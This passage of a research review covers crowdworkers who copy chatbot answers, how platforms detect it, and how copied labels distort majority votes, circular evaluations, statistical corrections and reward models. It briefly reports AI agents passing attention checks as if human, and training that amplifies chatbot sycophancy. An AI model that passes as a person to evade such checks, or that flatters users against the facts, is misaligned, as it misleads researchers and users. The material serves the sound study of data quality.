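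Workers' own reports were unreliable. In 31 cases, the worker had almost certainly used ChatGPT, because they answered impossibly fast or pasted in text with a trace of its interface. Only 11 of these workers admitted it, although the researchers had promised to pay them regardless of their answer.

The measures also had drawbacks. Disabling copy-and-paste removed some of the best evidence of who was using a chatbot. When workers were told directly not to use AI, the summaries that the classifier labelled as human kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. The classifier may have missed some ChatGPT summaries in the other groups, which would have raised those groups' scores. Summaries attributed to ChatGPT kept 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for the rest, but they resembled one another much more closely.

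A later experiment suggests that people who can't copy from a chatbot may find other ways to avoid the work. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so a few coordinated operators may have inflated the Mechanical Turk figure.

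When Xu and Malkin disabled copy-and-paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. They had to rely on other clues, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%. 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question asking for an explanation. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none when participants were asked to avoid AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

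The survey also included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood it. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. Careless annotators may likewise find clicking at random easier than asking a chatbot.

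### What workers' chat histories show

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained more direct evidence by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of when each worker started and finished each study. The data covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. In 12,564 of them, the worker had sent ChatGPT a message while doing the study. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in these conversations. By this measure, workers had ChatGPT's help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. Luna's classification matched a human reader's in 88 of 100 sampled submissions.

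| Task and platform | Date | Evidence | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | Writing style | 33–46% |
| Summaries, Prolific | July 2023 | Writing style | 28–35% |
| Drone survey, Prolific | July–August 2025 | Pasting and admissions | 8% |
| Drone survey, Mechanical Turk | July–August 2025 | Pasting and admissions | 84% |
| All kinds of studies, Prolific | December 2022–February 2026 | Chat histories | 1% |

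About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, which is less surprising given that they averaged more than 1,700 submissions each. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Even those 21 had help with about one in 18 of their submissions, calculated from the published figures. The 1% average is a poor guide to any single labelling project, because a project with a few dozen workers could have no heavy users, or a single one who supplies a large share of its labels.

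Workers seem to underreport their use of AI. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The figure was 14% when respondents reported only how many statements on a list were true, which hid their answer about AI. But about 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the workers who shared their histories, at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have used it for a study. People may have forgotten occasional use, or the workers who shared their histories may have used ChatGPT for studies more than most.

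Some researchers also use AI to answer surveys. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about crowdsourcing and did not ask them to avoid AI. Nine of the 155 who completed the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

The 1% figure could be too low for Prolific as a whole, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and couldn't see whether those people submitted its answers.

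The figure is even harder to apply to annotation, because the study doesn't report how many submissions overall were labelling tasks. About 53% of the assisted submissions included help with a choice, rating or exact answer, so workers don't use ChatGPT only for writing. Workers were also more likely to get help with longer and better-paid studies, which suggests that the rate could be above 1% for jobs that involve comparing long chatbot answers.

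Workers who used AI ran little risk of losing pay. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 for which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all of them.

### Surveys that an AI agent completes alone

A worker could also leave an entire task to an AI agent, a program that can read web pages and fill in forms by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, simple questions meant to catch careless respondents. This shows that agents can pass as people, but Westwood did not measure how many were doing so.

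In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and monitors behaviour across many studies. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two audits in 2026 looked for AI agents on real platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that commercial agents usually failed and people usually passed. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The rate was 6% on Prolific, about 9% to 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

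The other audit, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% elsewhere. The Mechanical Turk agents behaved more like scripted bots than language models. This audit's figures may be lower than the first audit's because it looked specifically for automated responses, whereas people who looked up answers or pasted text could also fail the first audit's tests.

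Prolific funded the second audit and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The first audit, which used different tests, also found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

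Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote in an open letter that the threat from agents currently appears "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use. The company introduced a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and one for automated behaviour in February 2026. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the text check covers only open-ended questions. An annotator who asks a chatbot which option to choose and then clicks that option could therefore pass both checks.

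### Which tasks still need a person?

Experimental economists often measure effort by paying people to do tedious tasks and counting the correct answers. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether AI could do eight of these tasks. They gave each task 20 times to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
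| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 98% |
| Decoding a string with a table of letters and digits | 94% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90% |
| Reading distorted text | 77% |
| Copying a string of symbols exactly | 37% |
| Counting the zeros in a grid | 27% |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 25% |

The last three tasks protect less against model use than the averages suggest, because the best model for each did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on copying symbols and 85% on counting zeros, while GPT-5.2 scored 85% on Sudoku. Belotti and colleagues also set strict limits on time and the length of the models' reasoning, and counted an answer as wrong if it exceeded either, so some failures may have come from the limits. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so the tasks probably offer even less protection now.

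Using any of the models would also have been profitable on average. At 25 cents per correct answer, 20 correct answers would earn $5, while even the most expensive model cost less than 40 cents for 20 attempts. A high score in unsupervised online work is therefore no longer good evidence that the worker made an effort, and neither is an annotator's accuracy when a chatbot can produce the right labels.

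Belotti and colleagues recommend looking for signs that a person is doing the work, such as improvement with practice, fatigue or a response to higher pay. Promising the models money made no difference to their accuracy. Looking for these signs could help identify someone who uses a model for everything, but people who consult one only occasionally would still get tired and respond to pay.

### Detecting copied labels without gold labels

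Comparing annotators with one another can reveal some copying even when nobody knows the right answers. Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers match or predict other people's. Careful annotators tend to agree because they have examined the same item. One of these methods, correlated agreement, subtracts the agreement expected between labels for different items. Two people who choose B every time then earn no score from agreeing, because they agree just as often on different items as on the same one.

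This breaks down if annotators consult the same chatbot. They agree on each item because they have copied the same label, and may score higher than people who judged it carefully. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this by having the developer label the items with a model too. The developer groups items by the machine's label and, within each group, calculates

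score = P(two annotators agree on the same item) − P(they agree on two different items).

The final score is the average across groups, weighted by their size. Because the score conditions on the machine's labels, annotators get credit only for agreement that those labels don't already explain.

Suppose A and B are each the better answer half the time, and the machine and careful annotators are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. On the items that the machine labels A, two careful annotators are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Each chooses A for 68% of these items, so on two different items they agree 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, 11.5 percentage points. Two annotators who copy the machine choose A every time, so they agree 100% of the time on both the same item and different items,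 which gives them a score of zero.

| Pair of annotators | Agreement on the same item | Score without grouping | Score after grouping by machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 68% | 18 points | 11.5 points |
| Both copy the machine | 100% | 50 points | 0 |
| One careful, one copies | 68% | 18 points | 0 |

In practice, a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it always gives the same answer for 80% of items and chooses at random for the rest. Two runs then agree 90% of the time, close to the 91% that Gilardi and colleagues measured for ChatGPT. If the developer and each copier use separate runs, two copiers score 8 points with each other, a copier scores 3.6 with a careful annotator, and two careful annotators still score 11.5. Careful work therefore remains the best strategy.

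The method assumes that the items are similar enough to compare, that each annotator labels many of them, and that at least two people label each one. It also assumes that careful annotators' errors are unrelated to the model's, which would be false if the same polished answer led both to make an error. Finally, after grouping, careful annotators must agree with each other more than copiers agree with them or with other copiers.

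These conditions are enough if people judge some items carefully and copy or guess on the rest. Deterring people from combining their own judgement with a chatbot's in any way would require the developer's machine labels to account for almost all the agreement between copied labels, and almost all the connection between copied labels and the right answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested these assumptions with five models, including GPT-4, on offensive comments and comparisons of chatbot answers. When the developer used the same model as the copiers, careful annotators generally had more agreement left after grouping, but the stricter condition for deterring every strategy did not hold.

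The researchers then replaced some of the annotators with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always chose the most common label. On the preference data, the method ranked a real annotator above a simulated one 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. On the offensive comments, its advantage was only one or two percentage points. They had to treat all the original annotators as careful, although some may have been copying or guessing too.

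An 85% success rate would still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators copy or guess, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 25 of them would also flag about 68 honest annotators. A low score is therefore a better reason to check someone's work than to refuse to pay them.

The method also becomes less sensitive as machines improve. If the machine in the example were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, two careful annotators would score only 3.4 points, and the developer would need roughly 11 times as many items to tell them from copiers with the same confidence.

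If the machine becomes better than people, the agreement that remains after grouping may come from mistakes that people share. In the emissions experiment, most annotators accepted figures that did not meet the definition. If a machine had applied the definition correctly, this scoring method could have rewarded those annotators for agreeing on the wrong answer.

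## What do copied labels do to the models and measurements built on them?

If a developer doesn't notice the copying, some of the labels it buys as human judgements are the machine's. A simple example with yes-or-no labels shows how this affects majority votes, tests of the machine, and statistical estimates.

### Majority votes and agreement

Suppose a machine and three annotators each decide whether a comment is offensive. Each is right 80% of the time when working alone, whether or not the comment is offensive, and their errors are unrelated. On each comment, each annotator copies the machine with probability r and otherwise judges alone. Copying doesn't change an annotator's accuracy, because the machine and the annotators are equally accurate, so an employer who checked annotators one at a time against gold labels wouldn't detect it.

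Copying does make the majority vote less accurate. With three annotators and r at 0.5, the majority is right 84.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% without copying. When the machine is right, each annotator is right 90% of the time, because half of the labels are correct copies and 80% of the rest are also correct. When the machine is wrong, each annotator is right only 40% of the time. If each annotator is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 97.2% in the first case and 35.2% in the second. The machine is right on 80% of comments, so the overall figure is 0.8 × 97.2% + 0.2 × 35.2% = 84.8%.

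Copying raises agreement between annotators even as it makes their majority vote less accurate. As in the earlier scoring example, two annotators who judge alone agree 68% of the time. An annotator who copies agrees just as often with one who doesn't, because the machine is as accurate as a person. Two annotators who both copy always agree. If each copies with probability r, both copy with probability r², so their agreement rate is r² + 0.68(1 − r²).

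| Share of labels copied (r) | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of the majority of three | Agreement between two annotators | Machine's match with one annotator | Machine's match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% | 68% | 68% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 88.1% | 70% | 76% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 84.8% | 76% | 84% | 90.7% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 81.5% | 86% | 92% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

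A project manager who used agreement to judge quality would overestimate it. If two annotators agree 76% of the time and their errors are independent, each must be right about 86% of the time, and a majority vote of three about 95%. If half of the labels are copied, the true figures are 80% and 84.8%. Fort and Sagot saw this on a small scale when their two annotators agreed more often, partly because both kept the same wrong tags.

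Adding annotators improves accuracy only up to a point. When annotators copy half of their labels from the machine, a majority vote of five is right 85.7% of the time, but a majority vote of 101, which would almost never be wrong without copying, is right only 80.4% of the time. When the machine is wrong, only about 40% of the annotators choose the right label, and in a large crowd the other 60% almost always outvote them. The same happens whenever annotators copy more than 37.5% of their labels.

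Survey statisticians express this kind of loss as an effective number of independent judgements. If the errors of n people have a pairwise correlation of ρ, those people are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. In the copying example, ρ equals r², so when half of the labels are copied, 100 annotators are worth about 3.9 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than four. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to annotators who work under shared stress. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who give preference labels.

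### Testing a machine on its own answers

Copying also makes the machine look better than it is. The machine matches a copied label every time and an independent one 68% of the time, so if an annotator copies a share r of the labels, the machine matches that annotator at a rate of r + 0.68(1 − r). With half of the labels copied, its score rises from 68% to 84%. Researchers call it circular evaluation when a system is scored against labels it helped produce, as GPT-4 was in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

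A circular test can also rank the less accurate machine higher. Suppose a second machine is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first machine's. The second machine matches an annotator's labels 74% of the time, however many of them the annotator copies from the first machine. The first machine matches 68% of the labels if none are copied, 74% if about 19% are copied, and 84% if half are copied.

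Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. When the researchers used one model's answers as gold labels, models less accurate than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low. Labels that annotators copied from one model would probably bias a test in the same way.

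A second AI model is therefore a poor substitute for a human annotator who works without seeing AI labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judges may share mistakes, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The data could not distinguish between these explanations.

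The clearest demonstration of circular evaluation comes from search. In the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, 75 systems retrieved passages for 301 queries. A tool called UMBRELA used a language model to label how relevant each passage was, and people separately labelled the passages for 27 of the queries. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before the test.

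Reordering improved the results as judged by people, so the machine labels contained useful information. But the labels could no longer measure quality. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher scores for putting relevant passages near the top, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by people's. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and people ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, they disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

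The simulation is an extreme case because every system used exactly the labels that later scored it. Also, 27 queries are too few to rank the top five reliably. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which presents the same demonstration, considers the machine's labels valid for systems that don't contain such an evaluator. However, Clarke and Dietz had also entered the test with a real system that imitated the evaluator, using a language model with a different prompt. That system ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

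The TREC organisers also had people refine UMBRELA's labels. According to Clarke and Dietz, the organisers found that this brought the results no closer to those from fully manual labelling, and concluded that involving people had no obvious benefit. But the results would look the same if the reviewers had mostly kept the tool's labels. In that case, the reviewers added little because they started from those labels, and people who labelled without seeing them might still have added a lot.

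### Correcting a machine with a small human sample

Researchers often want a statistic instead of a label for each item, such as the share of a million comments that are offensive. A machine can label all the comments, but its mistakes may make the estimated share too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of human-labeled comments to remove this bias.

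1. The machine labels all million comments and calls 40% of them offensive.
2. People label a random 1,000 of the comments.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of labels on those 1,000. Suppose people call 30% offensive and the machine calls 40% offensive, so the machine is 10 points too high.
4. The researcher subtracts the 10 points from the machine's figure for the million comments and gets 30%.

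In general,

estimate = machine's average on all items + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample.

The human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 30%, but a less precise one. If the machine wrongly flags 12% of comments and misses 2%, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the human labels alone. A more accurate machine would make the corrected estimate more precise. According to *Beyond Hard Labels*, a related method called design-based supervised learning makes similar corrections for statistical models that use machine-labelled text.

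The correction assumes that the human labels are independent of the machine's. Suppose the machine labels 40% of the sample offensive, and people working on their own would label 30% offensive. If people copy half of their labels from the machine, they label 35% offensive. The machine then seems 5 points too high instead of 10, and the corrected estimate is 35% rather than 30%. Copying a fraction r of the labels leaves a fraction r of the bias in place.

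Copied labels also make the result look more precise. They never differ from the machine's labels, so the sample contains fewer disagreements between human and machine, and the margin of error shrinks to about 1.6 points. The researcher would report a range of roughly 33% to 37%, which doesn't include the true 30%. A larger sample would narrow the range without correcting the error.

Developers can apply the same correction while training a model. At each step, they compare how the human labels and the machine's labels for the same items would adjust the model, then use the difference to correct the adjustments from a much larger set of machine-labelled items. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the number of human labels limits the precision of the usual version. Adding machine labels can't overcome this limit unless the human and machine labels' effects on the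 model are perfectly correlated.

Their own method therefore applies only part of the correction, which reduces noise but leaves some bias. A correction with weight a leaves a fraction 1 − a of the machine's bias. They report that the method outperforms earlier correction methods on several kinds of training when human labels are scarce.

Copied labels would leave more bias than the developer intended. With a weight of 0.8, 20% of the machine's bias should remain. If annotators have copied half of the human labels, the correction is half the intended size and 60% of the bias remains. Even more could remain, because the method chooses the weight partly from how biased the machine appears, and copying hides some of the bias. Frankel and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so their experiments don't test the effect of copying.

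### From preference labels to a reward model

A reward model learns from many pairs of answers, so a machine's labeling mistakes partly cancel out if they follow no pattern, even when every annotator has copied them. Mistakes that recur whenever one answer has some feature, such as greater length, don't cancel out, because the model can't distinguish them from a preference for that feature.

Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, vague one, and the machine always chooses the long one. The table uses the standard reward-model formula to show what happens if half the labels don't come from careful judgement.

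| Source of the labels | Labels favouring the short answer | Resulting difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| All careful judgements | 60% | Short answer leads by 0.41 |
| Half careful, half coin tosses | 55% | Short answer leads by 0.20 |
| Half careful, half copied from the machine | 30% | Long answer leads by 0.85 |

Labels chosen by coin toss weaken the preference but don't reverse it, so the developer can compensate by collecting more labels. In this example, the preference reverses once annotators copy more than a sixth of their labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind would then only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

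The chatbot's training can then enlarge even a small shift in preferences. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, in the ideal case, raising one answer's reward by s relative to another's multiplies the odds that the chatbot will choose it over the other by e^(s/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a shared bias moves preference for an answer from 50% to 53%, its relative reward rises by about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, this more than triples the odds that the chatbot will choose that answer.

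In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse one such bias, annotators' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They prove that light training makes this behaviour more common if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough. The effect is small if the original chatbot almost never gives such answers, because there is little to amplify. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every setting. This bias didn't come from copying, but a reward model would respond to a copied preference in the same way.

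### Experiments with corrupted labels and assisted annotators

No study has directly tested whether a reward model learns a machine's mistakes from the preference labels of annotators who saw the machine's choices. Such a test would compare a reward model trained on those labels with one trained on labels from unaided annotators. Researchers have instead corrupted existing labels or given annotators other kinds of help.

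In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winning and losing answers in some pairs from a public set of preference labels, then trained small reward models on the result. Random swaps did limited damage. Halving the average difference in score between good and bad answers required swapping 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The usual test, which counts how often a reward model prefers the right answer, barely detected the problem, since swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

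Random errors did some harm, however. As the labels became less informative, the reward models relied more on answer length, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu also used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, even though the reward model gave them higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew.

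In Wu's experiment, the damage to the reward model depended more on which labels were wrong than on how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of what the model had learned intact, while reversing them on the 30% with the closest scores erased nearly all of it. This is worrying if annotators copy mainly when they can't decide. But the experiment probably overstates the damage from copying, because Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, and copying would reverse only those the machine got wrong.

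Another of Wu's experiments suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices wouldn't reliably expose copying. Fifty people chose between two answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if it were their choice. They noticed the swap in only 9% of those cases. Some explanations praised details found only in the rejected answer.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also tested reward models on corrupted labels. One kind of corruption, which it calls systematic noise, moved a graded preference one step towards either answer with equal probability. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the test doesn't resemble annotators who all copy a machine's bias towards long answers.

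The closest experiment with real annotators is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs, with a different amount of help for each set. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on standard tests.

| What annotators had | Change in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
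| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. The gain of 0.4 could therefore reflect the choice of pairs, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. In a separate comparison, having language models check the pairs without people raised the score by only 0.1.

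Help from AI doesn't have to make preference labels worse. But the annotators in this experiment had to check facts with a search engine, and they had an AI assistant run any code to see whether it worked. These steps gave them evidence that neither they nor the AI had at the start. The rules also barred them from relying entirely on a language model. An annotator who sees only a suggested label doesn't get such evidence and may have no rule against relying entirely on the model.

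Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether assisted annotators made the same mistakes as the models that helped them. The language model wrote its notes after seeing which answer had earlier been labeled as better, so the notes may have hinted at that label and could have introduced some of these shared mistakes.

### When the machine's labels are better

The annotators discussed so far are at least fairly good at the task when they don't copy, but many annotators aren't. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Workers on Mechanical Turk agreed with one another hardly more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.07. GPT-4's labels from four versions of the instructions agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.71. This shows only that GPT-4 was consistent, but the researchers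 also had evidence about whose labels were correct.

Two experts judged every item on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Where the models were more than 95% confident, the experts sided with them more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when the researchers measured it against the corrected labels. A smaller model improved by up to 4% when they automatically reversed training labels that the language models confidently disagreed with.

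The corrected accuracy figures may be too high, because the experts never checked items on which the models and the original label agreed. In the copying example, the machine matches 68% of independent human labels. If perfect experts settle every disagreement, its score rises to 84%, above its true accuracy of 80%, because the 4% of items that both the machine and the annotator got wrong still count as correct. If annotators copied half of the original labels, these shared errors rise to 12% of items and the machine's score after the experts' review is 92%. Rechecking only the disagreements therefore works well only when the original labels are independent.

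Copying a good machine can still improve a dataset. If the machine is right 80% of the time, annotators who all copy it are too. If three annotators work alone and each is right only 60% of the time, their majority label is right 65% of the time. Their majority beats the machine only if each is right more than about 71% of the time. However, even the 60% annotators' independent labels help show where the machine is more likely to be wrong, which copied labels can't do. All three disagree with the machine on about 9% of comments, and the machine is right on only 54% of those, so a developer would know which comments to send to an expert.

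## How well do people judge the cases still left to them?

Routing leaves people with the items the machine is least confident about. This improves the final labels only if people judge those items better than the machine does, and help from the same machine could make their judgement better or worse.

### Sending people the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues took the 1,918 sentences in their Google DeepMind fact-checking study from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task searched the web before giving its verdict. In the first round, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked the same sentences without the model's help.

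| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 on which the machine was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Machine, with people labelling the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Individual annotators were right 75.1% of the time. The 280 doubtful sentences were harder for both people and the machine, but much harder for the machine. Its accuracy was about 92% on the other sentences and 61% on these, while the human majority's accuracy was 82% on the others and 71% on these. Using people's labels for the doubtful sentences corrected about 30 more mistakes than it introduced, which accounts for the whole 1.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy.

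Routing could not have raised accuracy much further, because about 125 of the machine's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it kept for itself. Even perfect human labels on the 280 sentences sent to people would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. People can add even less when the machine is better, as Agarwal and colleagues predicted for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so routing might do slightly worse on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds also beat the machine alone, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely luck.

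### Ten versions of the rating page

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the machine could help people with the sentences it judged badly. They made ten versions of the rating page and gave each to a separate group of about 72 people. One version offered no help, and eight showed different parts of the machine's output.

| Part of the output | What raters saw |
|---|---|
| Search results | The machine's search queries, with links and short extracts |
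| Evidence | Quotations it had selected, copied word for word from websites |
| Reasoning | The factual claims in the sentence, and how the evidence bears on each |
| Verdict | Whether the sentence was accurate |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with a percentage |

One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included the reasoning, the verdict or both, sometimes with the confidence. The tenth version was a debate, with machine-generated arguments that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. Every page with help carried a warning to raters that the information could be misleading.

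The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences in three of the groups. The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the machine's accuracy.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the machine was right | Where the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

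The machine's reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when the machine was right. When it was wrong, over-reliance on it lowered accuracy from 61.5% to about 45%. These effects largely cancelled out, so the third group's overall accuracy was not significantly better than the unaided group's.

Raters also over-relied on the machine when they saw only its verdict and confidence, even though that confidence never exceeded 62% on these sentences. Raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, also did worse on the sentences the machine got wrong, but neither drop was statistically significant. At least one narrowly missed significance, so showing the verdict alone may still do harm.

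A likely explanation is that the machine's reasoning and confidence give people grounds for accepting its verdict, since an argument with sources looks as if the checking has already been done. Raters who see only quotations still have to interpret them, and the quotations may be accurate and relevant even when the machine's conclusion from them is wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is one reason evidence did no harm when the machine was wrong.

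Raters took longer with every kind of help than without any, so saving time doesn't explain their over-reliance. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied. The sentences were so hard that many raters may have thought they couldn't earn the bonus. Even so, raters seem to have over-relied more because they were persuaded than because they put in less effort.

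The debate neither helped nor hurt significantly. It contained twice as much text as the next longest version, so raters may have ignored it.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Evidence with search results was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance that accuracy with at least one of them would differ this much from accuracy with no help could be as high as 19%.

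A follow-up with 264 people supported the result. With search results and evidence, individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority on 84.5%. The majority did better than individuals, so reading the same quotations had not led everyone to make the same mistakes. Routing with these majority labels raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3%. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

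### When the raters had practised

A third round tested practised raters with and without help. Individuals working alone labelled 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The table shows the accuracy of routing when these raters labelled the 280 doubtful sentences by majority vote.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
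| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Everything, including the verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the fullest display lowered it. On the 280 sentences, individuals who saw everything were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who had no help. Practised raters may have become good at finding evidence themselves, so they would gain little from the machine's search but could still follow its wrong verdicts.

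This round is a fairer test of evidence than the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because all the groups came from the same pool of practised annotators. An employer who tests an assistant on new annotators could easily keep using it after it stops helping them.

The reason for the raters' improvement is less clear. They may have learned to search better, and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The researchers compared whole groups instead of following the same people, so the results could also have improved because weaker raters stopped taking part. Raters may also have worked more carefully, as they completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the third, although the later figure includes groups that also had the machine's output to read.

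### Why most combinations do worse than the better partner

Few experiments have found that people and AI together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations.

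| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
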